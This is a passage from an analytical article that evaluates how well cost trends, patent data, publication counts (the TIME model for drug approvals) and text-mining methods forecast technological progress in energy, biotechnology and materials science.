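This is Moore's law with μ = −*wg*. As long as production keeps growing at the same rate, cost data cannot distinguish the two laws.

The energy supplied by solar power, for example, grew by an average of 44% a year for 30 years, according to *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022). If cumulative production grew at that rate while μ was −0.10, it doubled every 1.9 years, and costs fell by 17% with each doubling. If that growth slows to 10% a year, Wright's law predicts that costs will fall by 23% over the next decade, while Moore's law still predicts a 63% fall.

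If Wright's law holds, a government can also bring the price of solar panels down sooner by paying for more of them, which would make no difference if costs fell only with time, as in Moore's law. The cost record can't establish that buying more panels lowers their price, because lower prices also lead people to buy more panels.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues backtested Wright's law, Moore's law and four other formulas on 62 technologies. Wright's law produced the best forecasts, and Moore's law did almost as well. One formula that combined the two fitted past costs well but forecast so badly that the team dropped it from the statistical comparison. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

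Wright's law did only slightly better in this test, even though its forecasts took production as given, while a real forecaster would have had to predict that too. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws' cost forecasts were nearly always wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

### The expected size of the error

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong an extended trend is likely to be. They treat the logarithm of cost, *y*, as a random walk with drift:

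*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + μ + *n*ₜ

Each year the logarithm of the price changes by the drift μ plus a random shock *n*ₜ, whose standard deviation is *K*. If a shortage of materials raises the price one year, the price has no tendency in this model to return to its old path. The forecaster starts from the latest price and projects forward the average yearly change in its logarithm from the past *m* years.

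Such a forecast has two sources of error. Over τ years, the new shocks add up to a variance of *K*²τ. The forecaster has also estimated the drift from only *m* changes, so the estimate has a variance of *K*²/*m*. An error in the drift recurs every year, which multiplies its effect by τ and its variance by τ². The total is

variance = *K*²(τ + τ²/*m*)

For a technology with *K* = 0.15, about the figure for solar panels, the error of a ten-year forecast based on ten years of changes has a variance of 0.15² × (10 + 10), or 0.45, and a standard deviation of 0.67. The error is in the logarithm of cost, so one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of exp(0.67), or about 1.96, in cost. If the logarithm of cost has had a drift of −0.10 per year, the central forecast is 37% of today's cost, with a one-standard-deviation range from 19% to 72%.

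A 95% range is wider still, from 8% to 168%, partly because the forecaster has to estimate *K* from the same ten changes. Ten years of steady progress therefore don't rule out a higher price ten years later.

### Backtests on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, including chemicals, computer memory, beer and solar panels. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on only the five most recent yearly changes. Many of the forecasts overlapped, so they amount to far fewer independent tests. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted.

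The likely reason is that shocks tend to persist, with one bad year often followed by another. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by adding a fraction θ of each year's shock to the next year's change. The variance becomes

variance = *K*² × [−2θ + (1 + 2(*m* − 1)θ/*m* + θ²)(τ + τ²/*m*)] / (1 + θ²)

This reduces to the original formula when θ = 0, and it matched the errors in the backtests when θ = 0.63. The table shows how the correction changes the typical forecast error for a technology with *K* = 0.15.

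| Years ahead | 10 years of data, uncorrected | 10 years of data, corrected | 33 years of data, uncorrected | 33 years of data, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 times | 1.7 times | 1.4 times | 1.6 times |
| 10 | 2.0 times | 2.4 times | 1.7 times | 2.1 times |
| 20 | 3.2 times | 4.7 times | 2.3 times | 3.2 times |

Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 because it reproduced the errors, so the match in overall size is not independent evidence for the model. The stronger evidence is that this single value worked at almost every horizon from 1 to 20 years. But their estimates of θ from the individual cost records averaged only about 0.25, which is too low to explain the errors. The model is probably missing something, such as occasional changes in the drift.

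They also found that faster-improving technologies have noisier costs. On average, *K* was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the improvement rate. A technology improving at a rate of 0.5 would have a *K* of 0.40, and the uncorrected formula gives a typical error of a factor of six after ten years. A forecaster can be confident that such a technology will get much cheaper but can predict its price only very roughly.

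### Nuclear power and other costs that did not fall

Nuclear power emerged at about the same time as solar panels, but the cost of its electricity in the United States doubled or tripled. For several decades, expert forecasts of that cost were too low by roughly a factor of three. The random-walk method allows costs to drift upward, so extending the trend would at least have predicted further increases once costs had been rising for a few years. Some of the increase paid for greater safety, so it does not mean that the technology got worse.

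The patent methods work less well in such cases, because Triulzi and Magee's formula can't produce negative rates, and Benson and Magee interpreted the negative rates they got as slow progress.

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and backtested 53, after removing 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power, crude oil and corn. They decided which to remove from each technology's full record. This is a form of information leakage, because a forecaster partway through a record could not have known whether the technology would qualify by the end. The published error ranges may therefore be too narrow for a technology whose early progress might stop.

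The original 66 technologies were not typical either, since Farmer and Lafond mainly chose technologies with available data. Way and colleagues write that inflation-adjusted costs have stayed roughly constant for the vast majority of technologies. Their examples include carbon capture, which has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use. Even some renewables have become more expensive. Electricity from new hydropower plants cost 41% more in 2025 than in 2010, and geothermal electricity cost 53% more, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency's report *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026).

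### Forecasts of energy costs against outcomes

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tests earlier forecasts against the 2019 costs of six energy technologies. Some forecasts came from structured interviews with experts, and the researchers generated the others with four versions of Moore's and Wright's laws. The longest forecasts covered ten years.

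The models' central forecasts were closer to the actual cost than the experts' were for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account from one of the research institutes involved. The models' ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile also contained the actual cost much more often. Accurate ranges of this kind should miss only one time in ten. The experts' ranges tended to be narrower, so the experts were overconfident as well as less accurate.

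The comparison by Meng and colleagues is better evidence about experts than the audit by Mullins, in which nearly all the expert forecasts came from one report. But six energy technologies in a single decade are a small sample, and the same climate policies affected many of them. For five of the six, both kinds of method predicted costs that were too high. Meng and colleagues suggest that widespread policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector, which would have made many forecasts wrong in the same direction.

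The models used to advise governments on climate policy did much worse on solar power. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections from nine modelling teams of how fast solar installation costs would fall between 2010 and 2020.

| | Yearly fall | Fall over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Average projection | 2.6% | 23% |
| Limit that every projection stayed below | 6% | 46% |
| Extension of the long-run trend | about 10% | about 65% |
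| Actual | 15% | 80% |

The modelling teams called these figures projections, not forecasts, and many of their models included Wright's law. But they often added a minimum cost and a limit on how quickly anyone could build solar plants. Actual costs repeatedly fell below those minimums. Forecasters should still consider some limits, such as the minimum energy needed to desalinate seawater, which follows from physics. Way and colleagues know of no evidence for the minimum costs.

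Way and colleagues also backtested Wright's law with error ranges on solar power, wind, batteries and electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen. For solar, wind and batteries, most later costs fell within the 95% ranges. The forecasts were conditional, because the team supplied the amount of each technology that was later installed. They show that Wright's law describes the link between production and cost fairly well, but not that anyone could have predicted the boom in solar construction.

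Nagy and colleagues made a forecast without that help, using prices up to 2009 and Moore's law. They predicted that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030, which implies about 3.5 cents in 2025. Electricity from large plants costs about two-thirds as much, so the equivalent forecast for them is 2.3 cents, or roughly 3.5 cents after adjusting for inflation. The actual average for new large plants in 2025 was 4.4 cents. The forecast was a little too optimistic but well within its stated error, which by 2025 was about a factor of three either way.

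### Costs up to 2025

By 2025 solar electricity cost 89% less than in 2010, and electricity from onshore wind cost 71% less. Colin McKerracher of the research firm BloombergNEF reports that the average price of a lithium-ion battery pack fell 93% over the same period, from $1,474 per kilowatt-hour to $108. It fell 8% in 2025 alone, even though battery metals became more expensive, according to BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025).

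Some of the recent fall in solar prices came from shrinking profit margins rather than technical progress. Dardour and colleagues report that panel prices dropped by about two-thirds between 2022 and 2024, mainly because Chinese manufacturers had built so many factories that competition pushed prices close to the cost of production. Manufacturers can't keep cutting their margins once they have almost none left. In Farmer and Lafond's model for solar panels, a two-year drop this large is more than three standard deviations below the trend, even with the correction for persistent shocks. Such a drop should almost never happen, which suggests that the model underestimates sudden changes.

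Higher borrowing costs can also hide progress. Installing solar power became about 6% cheaper in 2025, but the electricity cost the same as in 2024, largely because borrowing became more expensive. Averages also depend on where people build. The average cost of onshore wind power in 2025 was $33 per megawatt-hour, but it was $51 excluding China, which installed most of the new capacity.

Dardour and colleagues expect installation costs to fall by about 40% for solar power and 20% for onshore wind over the decade to 2035. They describe these figures as indicative, not predictive. If costs kept falling at their 2010–2025 pace, the reductions would be 76% for solar and 45% for wind. The coming decade could therefore help show which of the two laws forecasts better. If growth in production slows and costs keep falling at the old pace, Moore's law will have been the better guide.

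### Patent-based rates against the later record

Almost all the performance records that Benson and Magee collected end by 2009, so extending them gives roughly the forecast that someone could have made in 2010. The table compares the rates measured from those records, and the two sets of rates estimated from patent citations, with what happened over the next 15 years. For solar and wind power, the outcome is the fall in installation cost per watt.

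| Technology | Earlier measured rate | Triulzi and Magee's estimate | Benson and Magee's estimate | Actual rate, 2010–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 0.095 | 0.161 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Onshore wind | 0.092 | 0.066 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Batteries | 0.070 (energy per kilogram) | 0.121 | Not published with the others | 0.17 (energy per dollar) |

Triulzi and Magee's estimates were closer to the actual rates of improvement than the earlier trend was for both solar and wind power. Their estimates correctly showed solar power improving faster than before and wind power improving more slowly. Benson and Magee's formula was also closer than the earlier trend for solar power, but for wind it gave more than twice the actual rate.

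This is encouraging for patents, but it is weak evidence that they forecast better than the trend. Triulzi and Magee published their estimates in 2020, so nobody could have used them in 2010. Judging by the uncorrected formula with 30 years of data, solar costs were only about one standard deviation below the extended trend, so chance could explain the trend's error. For wind, the result depends on the measure. The cost of wind electricity fell at a rate of 0.08, about as close to the earlier trend as to Triulzi and Magee's estimate.

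The battery figures are harder to compare because the earlier rate is for weight and the later one is for price. The patent-based estimate is the same for both, but a forecaster with a cost record can at least extrapolate the trend in the measure that matters to the buyer.

### What patents add

By a rough calculation, a patent-based estimate of a technology's improvement rate is about as accurate as one based on five years of cost changes, or ten if shocks persist as they did in the backtests. This assumes a rate of 0.10, yearly noise of 0.15, and Triulzi and Magee's typical error of a factor of 1.8, which means an uncertainty of about 0.065 in the rate. If half of the patent method's apparent error comes from errors in the measured rates, the equivalent becomes about ten years of cost changes, or twenty with persistent shocks. A patent estimate could therefore be useful for a technology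 with only a few years of prices, but would add little for one like solar power, which has decades of them.

In principle, a forecaster could combine cost trends with patent and publication data. Farmer and Lafond expect patents, research spending and production data to improve on the simple trend eventually. Way and colleagues left such variables out because data were scarce and nobody had properly tested models that include them. An additional variable can help a model fit past data without improving its forecasts, as happened with the combined formula that Nagy and colleagues tested.

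When a technology has no cost record to extrapolate, patents can still help to separate fast-improving technologies from slow ones. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a rival method. Experts judge how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation needs customising, and the forecaster then assigns it the range of cost reductions seen in similar technologies. The reasoning is that manufacturers can learn more from making millions of identical solar panels than from building a few power stations, each adapted to its site.

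In a check on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, which uses mirrors to collect heat, the predicted ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100%. But all three technologies were already well known and getting cheaper, and a wide range can overlap with actual costs and still be of little use. Even with a good estimate of how much costs fall each time production doubles, forecasters must decide which production to count. *The structure of technological learning* shows that forecasts for electrolysers differ considerably depending on whether manufacturers are assumed to learn from other countries and other designs or only from their own, even if the assumed cost reduction per doubling is the same.

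## Publication growth and the timing of new drugs

Biology has few running measures of progress like watts per dollar or the number of transistors on a chip, so forecasters can't predict when a line of research will produce a drug by extending a performance trend. Fred Ledley's group at Bentley University in Massachusetts counts papers instead. In *Patterns of technological innovation in biotechnology*, McNamee and Ledley (2012) compared the growth of research on antibodies, gene therapy and drugs made from nucleotides (the building blocks of DNA and RNA) with growth patterns in other industries, where new technologies seldom yield successful products until they mature. The group then turned the comparison into a formula, the Technology Innovation Maturation Evaluation (TIME) model.

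### How the TIME model dates maturity

The analyst searches PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical literature, for papers on a drug's target, which is the molecule in the body that the drug acts on. The model then fits an S-curve to the logarithm of the running total:

ln *N*(*t*) = ln *L* / (1 + exp(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)))

The symbols mean the same as in the growth curves for fuel cells, but here the logarithm of the number of papers follows an S-curve, whereas for fuel cells the number itself did. The "initiation" point is the date when growth in the logarithm accelerates fastest, and the "established" point is the date when it slows fastest. These points lie at *t*₀ − 1.317/*r* and *t*₀ + 1.317/*r*, so a 25-year gap between them implies an *r* of about 0.105.

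The table shows what this means for a target with that *r* and an eventual total of 10,000 papers.

| Years since initiation | Stage | Papers so far | New papers per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Initiation | 7 | 1 |
| 12.5 | Midpoint | 100 | 24 |
| 25 | Established | 1,430 | 230 |
| 34 | Yearly output peaks | 4,100 | 350 |

The third row's label, "Established", is misleading because someone watching the field at that point would still see it growing rapidly. Only 14% of the papers have appeared by then, the total is growing by about 18% a year, and yearly output keeps rising for almost nine more years.

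### The drugs of 2010 to 2014

McNamee, Walsh and Ledley (2017), in *Timelines of translational science*, applied the model to 138 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2010 to 2014. They could not identify a target with certainty for 17 of the drugs, and the papers did not follow the curve for another 19, which left 102 drugs.

The median initiation point for these 102 was 1974. The median time from initiation was 25 years to the established point, 28 or 29 years to the start of clinical trials and 36 years to approval. The FDA approved none of the drugs before research on the target was established. Trials averaged 8.5 years for drugs that entered them after the established point and 11.5 years for those that entered earlier. The team valued this difference at $100–200 million per drug.

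The 36-year figure depends on the starting point. McNamee and colleagues cite a study by Eder and others that counted from the papers identifying a target or a promising compound and found a median of 22 years to approval. For drugs in both studies, the model's initiation point was on average about 12 years earlier than that study's starting point.

Cleary, Jackson and Ledley (2020) extended the analysis to approvals up to 2019 in *Government as the First Investor in Biopharmaceutical Innovation*. They modelled 232 of the decade's 356 new drugs and again found that the FDA had approved none of them before the established point. The two samples overlap, so this is only partly a new test.

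### Why the pattern may not be a rule

The way the group chose its cases would produce much of the 232-to-0 record even if no law of drug development were behind it.

Of the 102 drugs, 91 had targets with an initiation point before 1985. At the median pace, research on such a target would be established by 2010, before the first approval in the sample. The same would be true of most targets that biologists began studying in the 1970s, including those that never led to a drug. The group did not publish a comparison with such targets, so nobody can say whether established research distinguishes the targets that led to drugs from those that did not.

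The model is also poorly suited to detecting drugs that break the rule. If papers on a target were still growing exponentially when the FDA approved the drug, the curve would have little or no slowdown to fit, and the drug could end up among the 19 that the team set aside. If all 19 were exceptions, the share of approvals after the established point would be 84%, not 100%. These exclusions can't fully explain the pattern, though, because only four of the 102 approvals came within five years of the established point. If the method were cutting off a large group of early approvals, more of the remaining ones should be close to that point.

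McNamee and colleagues expected their rule not to apply to drugs found by phenotypic screening, in which researchers look for compounds that have a useful effect on cells or animals, without needing to know the target. But all 15 such drugs in the sample also won approval after the established point, and ten entered trials after it, about the same proportion as for other drugs. The rule may therefore hold for a reason other than the one they proposed, such as the age of the field.

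A simpler problem with the difference in trial length is that the study included only drugs approved between 2010 and 2014, which builds in a link between starting trials early and taking a long time. Suppose research on a target became established in 2000, and two drugs won approval in 2012. One entered trials in 1999 and took 13 years, and the other entered in 2003 and took nine. If the first had also taken nine years, it would have been approved in 2008, too early for the sample. The date when research became established varies from target to target, which weakens this link but doesn't remove it. Following every drug that entered trials in a given year would avoid the problem.

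### The missing failures

The sample also leaves out every drug that failed. The table shows why this matters for someone deciding whether to start a trial. In its hypothetical example, 1,000 drugs enter trials and 100 succeed. Of those 100, 72 began after the established point, as in the real sample.

| Share of failures that began after the established point | Success rate if begun after | Success rate if begun before |
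|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14% | 6% |
| 72% | 10% | 10% |
| 90% | 8% | 24% |

The published data are compatible with all three rows, so waiting could more than double the chance of success, make no difference, or cut it by two-thirds. An investor who always waited would have turned down 29 of the 102 drugs that eventually succeeded.

McNamee and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how many failures came from immature science, that their data do not establish a cause, and that settling the matter would require studying failed compounds. Drugs also fail for reasons unrelated to the target, such as unexpected toxicity, and companies abandon up to a third for commercial reasons.

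The group's other work includes failures. In *Modeling timelines for translational science in cancer; the impact of technological maturation*, McNamee and Ledley (2017) summarise a study of biotechnology companies that went public around 2000. None of those with young technologies developed a successful product from them, while companies with more mature technologies developed several. The group also found that early programmes in antibodies, nucleotide drugs and gene therapy had all failed. This is better evidence than a list of approved drugs. But most drug programmes fail however mature the technology is, and many companies working on gene therapy in the 1990s shared the same unsolved problems, so their failures count as only a few independent cases.

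### A longer record in cancer

McNamee and Ledley's own study covers cancer drugs, coincidentally also 138, with approvals going back decades, so early approvals could appear in the data. They fitted the model to broad fields, such as monoclonal antibodies, instead of individual targets. Of the 73 drugs that scientists had designed around a target or made from biological molecules, 10 (14%) won approval before the field was established, compared with 44 of the 65 (68%) found by phenotypic screening.

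So the rule has exceptions when the data allow them, but it separates the two kinds of drug as the theory predicts. Part of the contrast is due to when the drugs arrived. Targeted and biological drugs began to arrive in numbers only in the late 1980s, after older fields had matured, whereas companies had been selling drugs from phenotypic screens since the 1950s.

McNamee and Ledley could not rule out that cause and effect run the other way. When a drug nears approval, academics may lose interest in its target and publish less, which would create the slowdown that the model uses as a sign of maturity. They argue that phenotypic drugs should then show the same pattern, but those drugs don't. An approval can also prompt many clinical papers, which moves the fitted established point later.

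### Could anyone have used it at the time?

The fitted curves use data from long after the dates they mark. For a target that became established in 1999, the team had more than a decade of later papers. A forecaster in 1999 would have seen only exponential growth, with no reliable way to tell when it would end, as is generally true early in an S-curve. McNamee and Ledley say their methods can't predict when growth will slow.

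The searches also rely on hindsight. Kalydeco, a treatment for cystic fibrosis, acts on a protein called CFTR, and the model dates the initiation of research on CFTR to 1976. Researchers did not discover the protein until the 1980s, so nobody could have searched for it by name in 1976. The team also used hindsight to choose the formula. Another curve fitted the publication counts slightly better on average, but the team preferred one whose initiation dates matched the breakthroughs described in review articles. The match between those dates and the breakthroughs is therefore not independent support for the model.

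McNamee and colleagues say they have not explored how well the model predicts. Later technologies offer a rough check.

### Gene therapy

Gene therapy treats disease by putting a working gene into a patient's cells, usually inside a modified virus. When the first trials began in the late 1980s, enthusiasts expected it to treat inherited diseases within a decade, according to *Biological Barriers for Drug Delivery and Development of Innovative Therapeutic Approaches*. In 1999 an 18-year-old volunteer died from an immune reaction to the virus, and gene therapy later caused leukaemia in several children. European regulators first approved a gene therapy in 2012.

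Ledley's group tracked more than $5 billion of investment in gene therapy companies before 2012. Most of the money went into technologies that had not reached the midpoint of their curves, and none of it had led to a product. In 2014 the group judged that the technologies were approaching the maturity that products seemed to need. US regulators then approved Imlygic, a virus that attacks melanoma, in 2015 and Luxturna, for an inherited form of blindness, in 2017. *Nucleic Acid–Based Therapeutics in Orphan Neurological Disorders* includes both in its list of drugs.

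This is the model's best result, because the judgement came before the approvals. However, the judgement included no date, and publication counts were not the only evidence available. In 2008, small trials reported improved vision in patients with the same form of blindness, so a forecaster who read trial results could have reached the same conclusion years earlier.

The slowdown in papers may not reflect maturity either. Ledley's group suggests that publishing slows once most of the big questions have been answered. But *Gene Therapy Leaves a Vicious Cycle* describes how deaths and other setbacks sharply reduced research funding. Less funding would also slow the growth in papers, so the slowdown is as ambiguous here as it was for fuel cells.

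Approval did not guarantee that patients would get the treatments. Europe approved Glybera in 2012, but its maker let the licence lapse in 2017 because of high costs. *Clinical hematopoietic stem cell-based gene therapy* reports that another company withdrew two approved therapies, Zynteglo and Skysona, from Europe after failing to agree on payment.

### Messenger RNA vaccines

In 2020 Ledley's group applied the TIME model to technologies behind the 165 COVID-19 vaccines then in development. Vaccines made from DNA, from viral vectors (harmless viruses that deliver a gene) and from laboratory-made proteins had all passed their established points before 2010. Messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines carry instructions that the patient's cells use to make a piece of the virus, so that the immune system learns to recognise it. The number of papers on these vaccines was still growing exponentially and had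 reached only 767 by the end of 2019.

In the first version of the analysis, written while the trials were under way, the group called the prominence of mRNA among the leading candidates "of some concern" and warned that such immature technologies might be substantially more likely to fail or be delayed.

US regulators authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech mRNA vaccine for emergency use in December 2020. *Monkey pox*, a review of lessons from the pandemic, puts this at 326 days after the virus emerged. *The Coming of Age of Nucleic Acid Vaccines during COVID-19* lists eight mRNA vaccines in use in at least one country by October 2022, seven of which were versions of two products.

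The group submitted its paper to a journal a few days after the authorisation. In the published version, *NIH funding for vaccine readiness before the COVID-19 pandemic*, Kiszewski, Cleary and colleagues (2021) used the same papers, up to 2019, but dropped the warning. They wrote that mRNA research was "just now achieving" the maturity associated with successful products, although growth had slowed too little to calculate an established point with confidence. In the university's press release, *COVID-19 vaccines built on $17 billion in NIH funding*, Henrichs went further, reporting that mRNA had recently reached that point.

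One success doesn't refute a warning about risk, especially when governments were spending heavily to make several vaccines succeed. The change of interpretation is a bigger problem for the model, because the same counts supported concern before the result and reassurance after it. In this case, the model gave no firm prediction that could have been wrong.

Kiszewski and colleagues give good reasons why mRNA succeeded early. A vaccine needs cells to make a protein only briefly and in small amounts, whereas treating a genetic disease may require them to make it for years. Manufacturers could also produce the new vaccines with standard methods, which put these vaccines months ahead of conventional ones. Both arguments concern how demanding the task was, which a count of papers doesn't measure. They also caution that nobody had applied the model to vaccines before.

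### Skin replacements and CRISPR

A test by surgeons outside Ledley's group contradicted the rule. Climov, Panayi and colleagues (2020), in *The life-cycles of skin replacement technologies*, applied the model to products that replace skin lost to burns and wounds. Of 49 products built on a scaffold for new tissue, 37 appeared before that technology's established point in 2010. Integra, one of the best known, won approval in 1996. The researchers couldn't find an established point for skin products containing living cells, yet several of these products had reached the market.

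Regulation probably explains much of the difference. Almost all the scaffold products reached the market either as equivalents of an existing product or through a route that needs no prior approval. The developer of a new drug has to prove in trials that it works. If the TIME pattern is real, it may reflect how much knowledge it takes to meet the FDA's standard for drugs, in which case it would not apply to products held to a lower standard.

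CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, is harder to score because nobody appears to have published a TIME curve for it. Researchers first showed in 2012 that they could program it, and regulators approved the first treatment based on it, Casgevy, in late 2023. If initiation came in 2012, *r* would have had to be at least 0.24, more than twice the typical value, for the research to be established by the time Casgevy was approved.

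But an analyst could just as well count papers on the diseases Casgevy treats (sickle cell disease and a related blood disorder), or on the gene it edits, and get a much earlier start. The model has no rule for choosing among these searches. The same problem affects McNamee and Ledley's March 2017 forecast that the next cancer drugs were more likely to come from immunotherapy, genomics or gene therapy than from synthetic biology. Five months later the FDA approved the first CAR-T therapy, which reprograms a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. It is both an immunotherapy and a gene therapy, and many scientists also call it synthetic biology.

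### Predicting which papers will matter

The TIME model gives every paper equal weight. Other researchers have tried to identify the individual papers that will lead somewhere.

Hutchins, Davis and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting translational progress in biomedical research*, trained a machine-learning system to predict whether a clinical trial or treatment guideline would eventually cite a paper. The system used data on the paper's early reception, including what kinds of research cited it. With two years of such data, 84% of its predictions were correct. As with Finley's tornadoes, that figure overstates the system's skill, because most papers never influence a trial. The team also reported an F1 score, which like CSI combines precision and recall, of 0.56. This converts to a CSI of 39%, meaning that false alarms and misses together outnumbered hits by about three to two.

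That score is useful, but the target is close to the data. A citation in a trial report shows that clinical researchers found a paper relevant, but a citation from a failed trial counts as much as one from a trial that leads to a drug.

*Learning on knowledge graph dynamics provides an early warning of impactful research* (Weis and Jacobson, 2021) describes DELPHI, a system for predicting breakthroughs. Weis and Jacobson trained it on papers from 42 biotechnology-related journals to predict which new papers would rank in the top 5% for age-adjusted centrality in the network of science. In a blinded test on past data, DELPHI identified 19 of 20 important biotechnologies from 1980 to 2014.

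If DELPHI flagged 5% of papers, random choice would find one of the 20 on average, so finding 19 is far better than chance. But the test measures the share of known successes that DELPHI found. Flagging 5% of 100,000 papers would give a funder a list of 5,000, and the funder would still have to find the few that mattered. Important technologies also become central partly because they succeed, so a system that predicts centrality should do well on a list of known successes even if many of the other papers it flags lead to nothing important.

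Weis and Jacobson also published a list of 50 papers from 2018 that DELPHI predicted would reach the top 5%. They listed these papers before the outcome was known, so anyone can now count the misses as well as the hits.

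## Predicting new materials from published text

DELPHI ranks papers by their place in a citation network. In *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019) instead used the words in papers to look for promising thermoelectric materials, which turn temperature differences into electricity.

### From abstracts to a ranking

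The team collected about 3.3 million abstracts published between 1922 and 2018 and kept the 1.5 million that seemed relevant to inorganic materials. It used these to train Word2vec, a simple neural network that learns to predict which words appear near a given word. The training assigns each word a vector, here a list of 200 numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. The five compounds with vectors closest to that of LiCoO₂, a common battery material, were also battery materials, although the team had not programmed any chemistry into the network.

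Chemical formulas and ordinary words have the same kind of vector, so an analyst can measure how close a compound is to the word "thermoelectric":

similarity = (**u** · **v**) / (|**u**| |**v**|)

This is 1 if the vectors **u** and **v** point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The team ranked compounds by this measure and removed any that had already appeared in an abstract with "thermoelectric" or a related term. The top compounds that remained were the team's predictions. One of them, CsAgGa₂Se₄, ranked highly because of its links to words such as "band gap" and "optoelectronic", which are also common in work on thermoelectrics. The method can rank only compounds already written about, so it predicts new uses for known compounds.

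For the backtest, the team trained the model 18 times, once for each cutoff year from 2001 to 2018, using only abstracts published before that year. It then checked whether later abstracts mentioned the model's top 50 compounds as thermoelectrics. On average, these compounds were eight times as likely as a randomly chosen unstudied compound to be studied within five years, though only the cutoffs up to 2014 left five years of later papers to check. The team had tuned the model on word analogies, not on which compounds later attracted interest, which limited information leakage.

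A random compound is an easy baseline to beat, because most thermoelectrics have a band gap (a range of energies that electrons in the material cannot have) and metals don't. Compared with random compounds that have a calculated band gap, the top 50 were only three times as likely to be studied. Leaving out compounds without a band gap would therefore have improved on random choice by a factor of about 2.7. Neither baseline accounts for how well known a compound is, although researchers are more likely to test one that appears in hundreds of papers than one that appears in a single paper.

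### What counted as a success

A prediction counted as a success if a later abstract mentioned the compound alongside a thermoelectric keyword. By this rule, a compound would succeed even if the abstract reported that it performed badly, and an excellent thermoelectric would fail if nobody tested it. Tshitoyan and colleagues interpret the ranking as the likelihood that a compound will appear with the word "thermoelectric", so it is a forecast of attention, like the forecasts of surging research clusters.

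Word2vec is also poorly suited to separating good results from bad. It gives each word one vector regardless of context, a limitation that *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction using Machine Learning* (2026) notes in a review of such methods. The team replied that abstracts tend to emphasise positive findings, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

Two further comparisons concern quality. The standard measure of a thermoelectric is

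*zT* = *S*²σ*T* / κ

where *S* is the voltage produced per degree of temperature difference, σ is electrical conductivity, *T* is temperature and κ is thermal conductivity. The team looked up calculated values of *S*²σ, known as the power factor, for its ten highest-ranked compounds. They averaged 40.8, compared with 11.5 for other unstudied compounds and 17.0 for known thermoelectrics (in microwatts per centimetre per kelvin squared).

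This is encouraging, but the power factor leaves out thermal conductivity (κ), so a compound that conducts heat too well to be a good thermoelectric could still score highly. The calculated power factors also correlated only weakly with measured ones, with a rank correlation of 0.31, where 1 would mean the same order.

The text-based ranking did better. Across 83 materials, its correlation was 0.59 with measured power factors and 0.52 with measured *zT*. But the team tested the model trained on the full literature, which probably included many reports on the same materials. If researchers write more about materials that perform well, the ranking partly reflects results they had already published. The comparison doesn't show that the model could have ranked the materials before anyone measured them.

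The team also followed the top five predictions from its 2009 list. Researchers reported one of them, CuGaTe₂, as a thermoelectric in 2012, and it is now one of the best thermoelectrics known. Others suggested that two more were good thermoelectrics eight or nine years after the list's date. When the paper appeared, nobody had studied the remaining two, which contain toxic or expensive elements. One excellent material in five is a good result for a laboratory choosing what to test, but five compounds from one list are too few to establish a success rate.

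Anubhav Jain, one of the study's leaders, told Berkeley Lab that the algorithm could find things "that people should study but haven't studied so far". The backtest can't confirm this, because it counts a prediction as correct only if people later studied the compound.

### The scientists behind a prediction

Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, repeated the test but added information about who wrote the papers. They built a network that links each paper to its authors and to the materials and properties it mentions. A random walk through this network starts at a property such as "thermoelectric", moves to a paper that mentions it, then to an author or material in that paper, and then to another paper with the same author or material. The walk imitates a scientist who reads papers and talks to colleagues. Sourati and Evans treated 250,000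 walks per property as sentences and trained Word2vec on them.

They used papers from before 2001 to predict 50 materials for each of three properties, and counted how many were discovered by 2018. They, too, counted a material as discovered when a paper first mentioned it with the property. On average, their predictions were about twice as precise as those from abstracts alone.

Only part of this gain came from including authors. Walks that moved only between materials also clearly beat the original method, perhaps because abstracts contain so many irrelevant words. A second model, a neural network that works directly on the network of papers, gives a cleaner comparison because Sourati and Evans ran it with and without authors.

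| Property | Precision with authors | Precision without authors |
|---|---|---|
| Thermoelectric | 62% | 48% |
| Ferroelectric | 58% | 50% |
| Photovoltaic | 74% | 58% |

Here the authors were worth four to eight extra hits in each list of 50. The effect was somewhat larger in the random-walk model.

An author's name contains no direct information about how well a compound conducts heat or electricity. If names improve the forecast, the predicted outcome must depend partly on who is in a position to run the experiment. Sourati and Evans also ranked authors by how likely they were to report a new thermoelectric or ferroelectric material, and 40% of the top 50 did so within a year.

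But specialists may gather around certain compounds because those compounds are promising, in which case names would also be an indirect clue to quality. In the team's COVID-19 test, 42% of the drugs it had picked were in clinical trials by July 2021, compared with 12% of those picked from text alone and about 7% of all the drugs considered. The test cannot settle whether names are a clue to quality, because it counted a drug's entry into a trial as a success whatever the trial's result. It measured which drugs doctors chose to try, not which ones worked.

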